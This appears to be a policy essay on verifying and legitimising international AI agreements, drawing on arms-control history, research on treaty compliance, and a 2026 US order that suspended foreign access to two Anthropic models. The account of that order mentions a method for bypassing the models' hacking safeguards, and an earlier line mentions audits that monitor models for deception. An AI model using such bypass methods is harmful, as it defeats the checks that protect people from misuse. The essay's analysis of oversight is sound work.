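An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee, as in the first step of Amodei's September plan. The evaluator could detect things that chip counts miss, such as a new algorithm or a model that the company uses only for its own research. Embedded evaluation is probably the best available check on automated AI research. But an evaluator may never hear of a project at another site or under military secrecy, and may be slow to complain if the company selects and pays them.

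Evaluators have only recently begun to work this closely with AI developers. Ansari describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest level includes inspections at short notice and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers say this level is not yet feasible. Allies could share evaluators under common rules on secrecy. But Washington would be very unlikely to let a Chinese official work inside Anthropic, and Beijing would have the same objection to an American at DeepSeek. Both might accept evaluators from a third country if they trusted those evaluators to report violations and keep everything else secret.

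Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively ready to use but are uncertain how well they would work, because that depends heavily on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that somebody will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know what a laboratory is doing.

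A democracy can protect a whistleblower through its courts and employment law, although officials may still prosecute one who reveals military secrets. A Chinese engineer might have to leave the country before he could safely report a violation. A treaty could require every party to allow confidential reports to an international body, but the engineer would have to trust the government he was accusing to comply.

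### Biological weapons: a rival inside without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included the main rivals but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, expanded a secret weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

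Western governments suspected a violation but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. So many people worked on the programme that even a tiny chance of each one talking should have exposed it sooner. In a closed state with strict secrecy, that chance must have been far below the 1 per cent in the example above. Any party could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Including a rival in an agreement does little to expose the danger if membership gives nobody the right to inspect.

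The 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have added declarations, visits and investigations. When the United States rejected it, American officials said that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the visits would reveal too little about violations and too much other information. European allies were ready to accept the draft, which shows that states with similar political systems can disagree about how much inspection is safe.

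### Missiles: two rivals with narrow access

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that rivals can accept close inspection. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because many were on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then found it could not accept them itself.

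The second round succeeded with narrower access. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators proposed continuous monitoring at one production site, where a sensor could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also came to think that their generals were protecting incompetence more than military strength. American inspectors then worked at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. An AI agreement would need a similar device that could confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model.

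Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a country can make states that expect deception willing to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This argument fits Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union fairly well, and it suggests that negotiators should have the technical tools ready before the politics changes.

The INF Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, but their inspectors needed access to seven other countries. American missiles stood in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and Soviet missiles stood in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. All seven countries agreed to inspections. Under a bilateral AI treaty, the United States and China would need similar consent to inspect data centres that their companies use in Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia.

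The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe see the time limit as a way to reduce what each side learned about the other's forces. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. Inspections can also stop ahead of schedule. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on longer-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Checks between rivals may therefore stop during a crisis, when each side most needs to know what the other is doing.

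### Nuclear safeguards: who has to believe the inspectors

When states were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to steal industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found that German officials also thought inspections could convince Moscow that they were not building a bomb. West Germany and its neighbours already had inspectors from Euratom, their own atomic energy community, and wanted to rely on them. The Soviet Union called this self-inspection. Under the compromise, the IAEA checks Euratom's findings for itself. Beijing would probably raise the same objection to a coalition of democracies whose evaluators examined only one another's laboratories, even if the evaluators were honest.

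For many years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, passed its inspections in the 1980s while running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors regularly visited. They discovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

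Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they let inspectors check every chip in the declared data centres but gave them no way to look for chips elsewhere. Supplier records would partly solve this. If Taiwan's records show that 300,000 chips went to buyers in a country that declares 250,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 50,000. This comparison needs both the supplier's records and the buyer's declaration, so it works best when the states that make the chips and those that use them belong to the same agreement.

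## Whether states with similar political systems restrain one another

An agreement would need fewer registries and inspectors if its members could count on one another to hold back. Supporters of a democracies-first coalition expect something like this, and political scientists have spent decades studying whether democracies treat each other better than other states do. Most of their evidence is about wars and ordinary treaties, whereas members of an AI coalition would also have to stop one another from building a technology that each of them wants.

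### Peace and restraint

Established democracies have rarely, if ever, gone to war with each other. *Beneath the Surface* (Davis and Leeds, 1999) examines the full range of friendly and hostile dealings between states from 1953 to 1978 and concludes that this peace is only the most visible effect of political systems on foreign relations. Others doubt that democracy is the cause. *Neoidealism and the Democratic Peace* (Henderson, 1999) credits nuclear deterrence, alliances, trade and the Cold War division into two camps. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry, 2021) finds that two autocracies ruled by dominant parties come into conflict about as often as two democracies do.

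Even if democracy does cause peace between democracies, they won't necessarily limit one another's technology. A government that doesn't expect its neighbour to attack has less reason to ask the neighbour to disarm. Britain, for example, has never made the removal of French nuclear missiles a priority. That is reasonable because missiles do nothing until someone decides to fire them, but the same attitude towards AI would be a mistake if the main danger is an accident in a friendly country's laboratory. Trust between governments could therefore make them slower to demand limits on AI.

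### Why democracies might keep their promises

Voters can remove a leader who breaks a public promise, so a democratic leader has a reason to make promises carefully and keep them. Independent courts can make a government obey a treaty that has become part of domestic law. Open debate lets foreign governments see whether a commitment has support at home.

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) adds a reason why elected leaders sign trade agreements. Voters cannot easily tell whether hard times come from bad luck or from favours to protected industries. If a leader breaks a trade agreement he has signed, other governments will complain and voters will hear about it, so a leader who wants to be re-elected can gain by signing. An AI treaty might work the same way if outside evaluators publicly reported when a government let a company skip its tests.

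Each of these mechanisms can fail. An election can bring in a government that never wanted the agreement. A handful of companies with a lot to lose will usually lobby harder than millions of people who each gain a little safety. Legislatures can refuse to ratify. American courts will not enforce many treaties unless Congress has passed a law to carry them out, and they usually defer to the president on national security. Voters will punish a breach only if they dislike it, and a president who lifted a cap on AI training might gain votes if people thought China was catching up.

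Brett Ashley Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argued that domestic institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit to future action. Comparing pairs of states, she found more cooperation between states with similar institutions than between a democracy and an autocracy. This gives some support to a coalition of like-minded states, but cooperation in her data includes many everyday dealings that require little of governments.

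### The evidence from alliances

Alliances are a harder test because a state may have to fight a war to keep its word. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that majorities change and that small groups opposed to helping an ally can block action. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid in war. Leeds, however, had found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance treaties.

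Part of the disagreement is about what counts as breaking a promise. An often-cited 1980 study found that states had honoured only about a quarter of their alliances in wartime. When Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell checked in 2000 what each treaty actually required, the figure rose to about three-quarters, because many of the states counted as breaking their alliances had never promised to fight in that particular war.

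In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested whether elections lead states to reverse policy. They examined alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001 and identified each time a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous leader. These changes were associated with a higher chance that a non-democracy would end an alliance early, but had no effect in democracies.

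This is encouraging for a coalition of democracies, though perhaps less so for an AI agreement that depends on the United States. American alliances mostly rest on treaties that the Senate approved. The Paris Agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not go to the Senate for approval, and a later president withdrew from both. An AI agreement that a president could accept alone would be quicker to conclude but easier for the next president to abandon.

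Democracies also tend to promise each other less. Their alliance treaties more often require governments to consult than to fight, and their defence pacts more often limit the wars in which members must help. A good record of compliance may therefore partly reflect modest obligations. The weak rules for private companies in the Council of Europe's AI convention would fit this explanation.

### Courts and elections

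Democracy usually comes with some rule of law, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, separated the two effects by studying a monetary rule. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, a state promises not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. A state can choose when to accept the article but cannot later withdraw. The promise is hard to keep when the country runs short of foreign currency.

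Simmons examined which of the states that had accepted the article imposed restrictions anyway between 1982 and 1995. She controlled for their balance of payments, swings in the prices of their imports and exports, and changes in world interest rates. Democracy made almost no difference, but a stronger rule of law made breaches much less likely. She measured the rule of law on a six-point scale that a risk-rating firm had designed for investors, with high scores for strong courts and orderly changes of government. Moving from 2.3 to 5.7 on that scale lowered the probability of a breach by 45 percentage points.

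Individual countries' records only partly fit the idea that democracies are more law-abiding. As of 1997, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had no recorded breaches, and neither did the United States or Germany. Britain had kept restrictions until 1971, and Italy had imposed them from 1975 to 1982. Simmons counted every restriction as a breach without checking whether the Fund's board had temporarily approved it, so some of these restrictions may have been lawful.

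The behaviour of other countries in the region mattered even more than the rule of law. An equally large increase (two standard deviations) in how often neighbours broke the rule raised the probability of a breach by 62 percentage points. Simmons thinks governments worry about how investors will compare them with similar countries. Investors have little reason to single out one offender when all its competitors are doing the same.

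Simmons's results suggest choosing coalition members more for their courts than for their elections. They also show why a monetary rule is an imperfect model for AI. The Fund rarely punishes anyone, and Simmons credits markets with most of the enforcement. Investors who avoid a country that blocks payments might welcome one that lets its AI companies train models faster. And if governments look to comparable states, the United States will probably pay more attention to China's behavior than to Denmark's.

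### Does signing change anything?

Simmons also compared states that had accepted Article VIII with states that had not. In otherwise similar conditions, the probability of restrictions was 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The effect was strongest in the first few years after a state lifted its restrictions. By the sixth year it had almost disappeared, because states that had gone that long without restrictions rarely reimposed them.

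A difference like this can mislead. Suppose 60 out of 100 states would keep payments free whatever happened, and 50 of those 60 sign a treaty promising this. All 50 will comply, although the treaty has changed no state's behaviour. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that Simmons had not allowed for hidden differences between states that sign and states that don't. When von Stein allowed for them, she found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

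Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. Neither side can settle the question by experiment, because researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random.

Screening would help the founders of an AI coalition only if joining required the applicant to give something up. They would learn almost nothing from Estonia's signature on a training limit about how it would behave if it had a developer like Anthropic or DeepSeek. Screening also cannot restrain a member that joined in good faith and later changed its mind.

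### Some autocracies look more reliable than others

If leaders keep promises because they have to answer to somebody, voters may not be the only group that can hold them to account. Senior party officials can sometimes remove an autocrat. In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) grouped autocracies by how power works inside them and found that most types signed and kept agreements about as well as democracies. The exception was bosses, Chyzh's term for personal rulers at the head of a party, who were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply.

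Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez reached a similar result in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014). They compared autocracies by how accountable leaders are, how freely those leaders can change policy and how transparent their governments are to outsiders. They found single-party governments more cooperative than personal dictatorships.

China is hard to place in these categories. It has a strong ruling party, but since Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit removed in 2018, it is less clear that anyone in the party could hold him to a promise. A researcher who classed China as an ordinary single-party state would expect it to comply about as well as a democracy, while one who classed Xi as a boss would expect it to comply less well. Chyzh also found that every kind of government was more willing to sign agreements with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to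 keep them. If Xi is a boss, US compliance with an agreement with China would therefore be in doubt too.

These studies weaken the claim that a treaty with China must be less reliable because China is not a democracy. They provide little evidence about caps on AI, because hardly any of the agreements they cover required a great power to give up something it considered essential to its security. A few historical cases are more comparable.

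### Two democracies and their cruisers

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington limiting their battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the talks and knew the lowest limit its government would accept.

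The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, but not their number. The navies then competed to build more of them. A cap on training compute could have a similar result if companies shifted their effort to improving algorithms.

President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to close this gap. France and Italy declined, which left Britain, the United States and Japan. British admirals wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect trade routes worldwide. The Americans wanted a lower total, equality with Britain, and freedom to spend their share on large ships with heavy guns. The talks failed after about six weeks. Britain and the United States had similar political systems, shared a language and had recently fought on the same side, but they could not agree, even with Japanese delegates trying to mediate.

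Interest groups made agreement harder. American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who spent the conference stirring up opposition to a deal. The public learned of the arrangement only in 1929, when he sued the companies for more money. By then Congress had authorised fifteen new cruisers.

The same three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930. Their political systems had not changed since 1927. President Hoover and Britain's prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had settled most of the differences beforehand, politicians had more control over the delegations, and the Depression was making warships harder to afford.

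Defenders of a democratic coalition can fairly cite the later history of the naval treaties. Many Japanese officers thought the London limits humiliating, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them, and Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936, after the military had gained far more power over its government. Britain and the United States stayed within the limits until then. But the United States gave up little by complying, because for years it did not build all the ships it was allowed.

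### Democracies and the bomb

At least five of today's nine nuclear-armed states were democracies when they built their first weapon: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Statistical studies have found little consistent relationship between democracy and nuclear programmes. But in *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators were more likely than other leaders to pursue the bomb, which fits Chyzh's results about bosses.

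| State | Government at the time | Military dependence on the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Democracy | High | Tested in 1952 |
| France | Democracy | Moderate | Tested in 1960 |
| Israel | Democracy | Low at first | Built weapons without announcing them |
| India | Democracy | Low | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Sweden | Democracy | Informal | Gave up its programme in the 1960s |
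| West Germany | Democracy | Very high | Signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 |
| South Korea | Dictatorship | Very high | Cancelled a key purchase in 1976 |
| Taiwan | One-party state | Very high | Stopped under pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 |

Britain had almost no open debate that could have restrained its decision to build the bomb. Clement Attlee and five other ministers made the decision in January 1947 without consulting the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of it over a year later from a short answer to a question. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. British ministers responded by building their own bomb. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. A country that loses access to a technology may decide that it cannot rely on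 its allies to supply it.

France's programme continued through a series of short-lived governments. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard, days before he lost office, ordered preparations for a nuclear test in early 1960, and Charles de Gaulle confirmed the plan that summer. French companies also helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona, so one democracy helped another get the bomb. President Kennedy pressed Israel hard for inspections in 1963. American scientists visited, but the Israelis controlled what they saw, and in 1969 President Nixon in effect accepted Israel's weapons as long as it neither tested nor announced them.

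India shows how elections can work against restraint. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test, and diplomatic pressure helped persuade the Indian government to call it off. The Bharatiya Janata Party promised in its 1998 manifesto to make nuclear weapons part of India's defences. It won power and tested that May, after hiding the preparations from the satellites. The tests were very popular. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years.

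Sweden is the best example of democratic debate keeping a government from building nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats argued publicly over whether to build them in the late 1950s, and women in the party led much of the opposition. The government kept postponing a decision and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Sweden was neutral, but many of its officers expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked, so they may have felt less need for a bomb than officers in an isolated country would.

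### How Washington stopped its allies

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States had to threaten to withdraw its protection, not just provide it, to make West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions. West Germany had Soviet divisions across its border and could not replace that protection. Gerzhoy expects such threats to work when an ally depends heavily on its protector and believes the protector might leave. France had more forces of its own and was further from the front line, so American pressure had less effect there.

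In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller attributes the apparently poor record of sanctions partly to selection. After Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the 1970s, states that depended on the United States mostly avoided starting a nuclear weapons programme, so Washington never had to punish them. It imposed sanctions on states such as Pakistan, which had already decided to endure them. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore leaves out most of the cases in which the threat worked.

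South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium after the United States threatened the two countries' whole security relationship. The United States also made Taiwan stop plutonium-related work in the 1970s and shut down a reactor in 1988 after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed the programme. Neither government was a democracy in the 1970s, but both relied on American protection. American objections did not stop India or France, which were both democracies.

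The United States could use its allies' dependence to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it did not always want to. It let Britain keep its nuclear weapons and later sold it the missiles to carry them. It also gave Pakistan aid through much of the 1980s because Pakistan was helping to arm the resistance in Afghanistan, although American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear work.

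### What CoCom could hold together

CoCom, set up in 1949, provides the longest record of democracies jointly limiting trade in advanced technology. Its members were Japan and most of the NATO countries. They kept lists of goods that none of them should sell to communist countries, and any member could block an exception. CoCom had no treaty, so each government applied the lists through its own laws.

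The United States usually wanted longer lists of restricted exports than its allies did. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents kept making exceptions for allies. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China, and other allies followed. The worst quarrel came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. Even Margaret Thatcher, his closest ally, refused to support the ban, and he withdrew it within five months.

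In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find, though some experts believe the Soviet navy had already solved much of the problem.

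Governments learned of the sale from Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal and wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted the company's denial and closed the matter. They reopened it only after the United States pressed them with more evidence. Japanese courts later gave two managers suspended sentences. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred Toshiba Machine's parent company from American government contracts.

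The breach shows that a democracy with working courts may still be slow to investigate one of its own exporters. It also shows that CoCom worked as well as it did because companies needed the American market, where Toshiba had far more to lose than it could earn in Leningrad. The Netherlands and Japan likewise joined the American controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after pressure from Washington.

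CoCom limited only what its members sold to an adversary. Japanese and American companies could develop machine tools and computers as fast as they liked, and their governments wanted them to. CoCom is therefore a precedent for denying chips to China but not for slowing AI development by a coalition's own members.

### What democracies have done about AI

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that France, India and China supported. British officials said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration was not binding, so signing it would have committed them to little. Neither country joined the Finnish–Norwegian call when it launched.

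The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI at home, but in July 2026 it postponed one of the main parts of its AI Act. Many of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Companies had asked for more time, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay is weak evidence about restraint on frontier AI because it did not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It does show that a democracy can change its timetable under pressure from business before a rule takes effect.

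The United States still relies on the voluntary White House accord, and no foreign government could enforce the promises companies made under it. But American officials can stop a model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order came from the Commerce Department, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, and the company had released the models only that Tuesday.

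National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was losing business and had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but it also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

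The government lifted the controls by 1 July, less than three weeks later. Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found the method (MLex, 2026). Fable 5 was to return gradually. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to American organisations first, and Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

The order restrained a leading developer, and it took effect faster than any treaty could. But it restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train the next ones. It also distinguished people by nationality, regardless of whether their governments were allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for British users.

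An ally deciding whether to join an American-led coalition would have reason to remember the June order. Access to American models is less valuable as a benefit of membership if Washington can withdraw it from allies in an evening without publishing its reasons. The ally might also wonder about the motive. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the administration had already put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the June order, but a clear legal procedure would make it easier to tell whether it did.

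### Regime type, dependence and leverage

Political systems explain part of this history. Britain and the United States kept their naval limits while an increasingly militarised Japan abandoned them, and Swedish voters and activists helped to stop their country from building a nuclear bomb. But political systems cannot explain why Britain and the United States failed to agree in 1927 and succeeded in 1930, or why South Korea's dictator gave in to American pressure that French politicians ignored.

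Dependence on the United States explains the nuclear and export-control cases better. Allies that could not replace American protection or the American market usually held back when Washington insisted. Britain is the clearest exception, and Washington chose to accept its bomb after a first attempt to deny it had failed. American leverage is therefore the best single explanation, but it requires both a dependent ally and an American government willing to use that dependence. This conclusion rests on a few cases, nearly all from the Cold War, when the Soviet threat made protection unusually valuable.

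If the same pattern holds for AI, a coalition could probably stop Japan, South Korea or Britain from hosting a dangerous project that Washington opposed. But the leading projects are in the United States, and no ally has comparable power over the American government. The United States has accepted limits on the size of its nuclear forces in agreements with the Soviet Union and then Russia, whose weapons it feared, but never in an agreement with its allies alone.

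## How membership affects legitimacy

If the United States and China accepted limits on AI because they feared each other, they would also be deciding for people in about 190 other countries. Whether they would have the right to do so is a moral question, separate from the factual question of whether those other countries would believe they did. The answers can differ, because people may support an institution that has no right to make rules, or ignore one that does.

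In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish these two meanings and write about the moral one. In their view, a legitimate institution gives states a reason to follow a rule even if they would have chosen a different one. Suppose Brazil would set a compute limit at 10²⁶ FLOP and an international body sets it at 10²⁵. If the body is legitimate, Brazil has a moral reason to respect the lower limit. Otherwise, Brazil need only consider whether it agrees with the limit and the consequences of breaking it.

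An institution can be legitimate without being fully just. States disagree so much about justice that if each supported only the institutions it thought fully just, they would support hardly any.

### Consent, procedure, representation and results

A body that sets limits on frontier AI could claim legitimacy because states consented to it, its procedures are fair, it represents the people it affects, or it produces good results. Buchanan and Keohane think the usual arguments from consent and representation are too simple.

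State consent is not always enough to make an institution legitimate, although international lawyers often treat it that way. A government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would give tyrannies a veto. It might also protect weak states, but Buchanan and Keohane think those states have more to fear from great powers acting outside institutions than from great powers dominating those institutions.

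The consent of democracies adds more to an institution's legitimacy than that of other states. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without it, though the presumption can be overcome. But a small democracy hardly consents freely to joining the World Trade Organization when staying out would cost it so much. Voters also have very little influence over the decisions of officials at international bodies. Giving every person in the world an equal say would solve some of these problems, but no existing political institutions could do it.

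Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine the continuing consent of democracies with three tests of an institution's conduct. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative should provide much more. It must also follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. An institution that fails one test may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

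Outsiders need information to apply these tests, so the institution has to publicly explain its main decisions and let critics challenge even the choice of whom it answers to. If it refuses, outsiders can assume it fails the tests, just as a buyer can assume a used car has faults if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

An AI body would find it difficult to publish all its evidence, because some of it would be company secrets or test results that could help someone make a weapon. It could still publish its reasons for choosing a threshold, the objections it received, and how many times states had refused entry to inspectors.

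### Whom the governments answer to

The case for a club of democracies is that voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly. But voters in Ohio are unlikely to punish a senator for harm done in Ghana, and Ghanaians cannot vote the senator out. Buchanan and Keohane add that democracies tend to be richer than other states, so a body that answers only to democracies may neglect the world's poorest people. They say the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

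A universal body gives Ghana a seat, but it also gives one to every dictatorship, and roughly half of the world's governments are not democracies. Equal votes for states also represent people very unevenly. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's population.

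States also have unequal stakes in AI rules. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that international law gets its legitimacy from agreements that democratic states make freely and fairly. Lefkowitz argues that, on this view, if states with unequal stakes had equal votes, the resulting law would be illegitimate. For Lefkowitz, the advantage of Christiano's approach is that states may decide whether to join an agreement. That freedom is less useful for AI, since a state that doesn't join a treaty could still be harmed by an AI accident.

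A universal forum is a reasonable place to find out who is exposed to a risk, even if its votes are a poor measure of what people want. An unelected government can still report facts that matter to its people. A delegate from Laos, for example, can report how few intensive-care beds the country has.

### A limit that other states drafted

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and to sell AI chips only to states that accept the ban. Kenya took no part in the talks, and nobody there represented Kenyans. The treaty would bind Kenya only if Kenya ratified it, but Kenya would lose access to chips if it refused, so its consent would be only about as free as a small democracy's consent to world trade rules. The argument that Kenya ought to respect the limit would therefore have to rest mainly on the treaty's results.

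Those results are good compared with having no limit, since Kenyans would be safer and no Kenyan company is near the threshold. They might be worse than the results of a limit that Kenya had helped to draft, because the two powers could, for example, exempt models they had already trained and charge everyone else to use them. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test, a better alternative counts against an institution only if states could adopt it without excessive burden. If broader talks would take five years, Kenya would have good reason to accept the two-power limit in the meantime and to demand a date for reopening it.

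Kenyans also have no say now, when a few companies decide how much risk to create for everyone. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals*, from the IISD, a Canadian research institute, quotes a UN warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Leaving people out of drafting a limit is a smaller wrong than leaving them out of the decision to build something that could kill them. This seems a good answer to Ryan's complaint about rules that others have designed, as long as the drafters also limit themselves. It fails if they keep frontier AI for themselves and forbid it to everyone else, because Kenyans would then bear the remaining risk with no share in controlling it.

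The two powers would need more legitimacy to shut down a data centre in a state that had refused the treaty. Wide membership would show that the demand for a shutdown came from more than two governments, but it would not settle whether the two powers had authority over that state.

### Which states are missing

The best-known count of who takes part in AI governance, now two years old, is in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles on AI, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, and declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 states had joined none.

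| UN regional group | States in none of the seven | States in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

The figure of seven is less informative than it sounds because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is more useful, although it leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated the count as if it covered every significant global initiative, but the advisory body had only taken a sample.

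*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. This figure is a judgement about influence, so the small difference from 118 does not mean that participation had improved. Attendance has improved since then, with 163 countries at the UN's Geneva dialogue, but a delegation can attend without having any influence.

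Companies and campaigners cannot easily make up for an absent government. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices about agendas, negotiation and implementation, even in forums that admit many other participants. Only a few states are consistently active.

Many of the others have been working on AI in regional bodies. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analysed 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. The African Union produced 99 of them, the South-East Asian association ASEAN 85, the Pacific trade forum APEC 72 and the G20 71. A language model did the first round of coding, and researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes.

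All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education, jobs, gender equality and climate, but they often chose different means. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC supports supervised trials of new products and policies, while the African Union wants data that represents Africans properly. Turobov and colleagues conclude that countries can cooperate without identical rules if their rules serve the same function. They also say these bodies rely on training and peer support to get members to comply.

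This is encouraging for rules on bias or transparency, but less so for a compute limit, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations is the same size in every country. None of the ten themes is about catastrophic risk or restraining frontier developers. The documents also show what governments discuss together, which may be quite different from what they enforce. The United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20, so nearly half of the documents come from bodies that include the leading powers.

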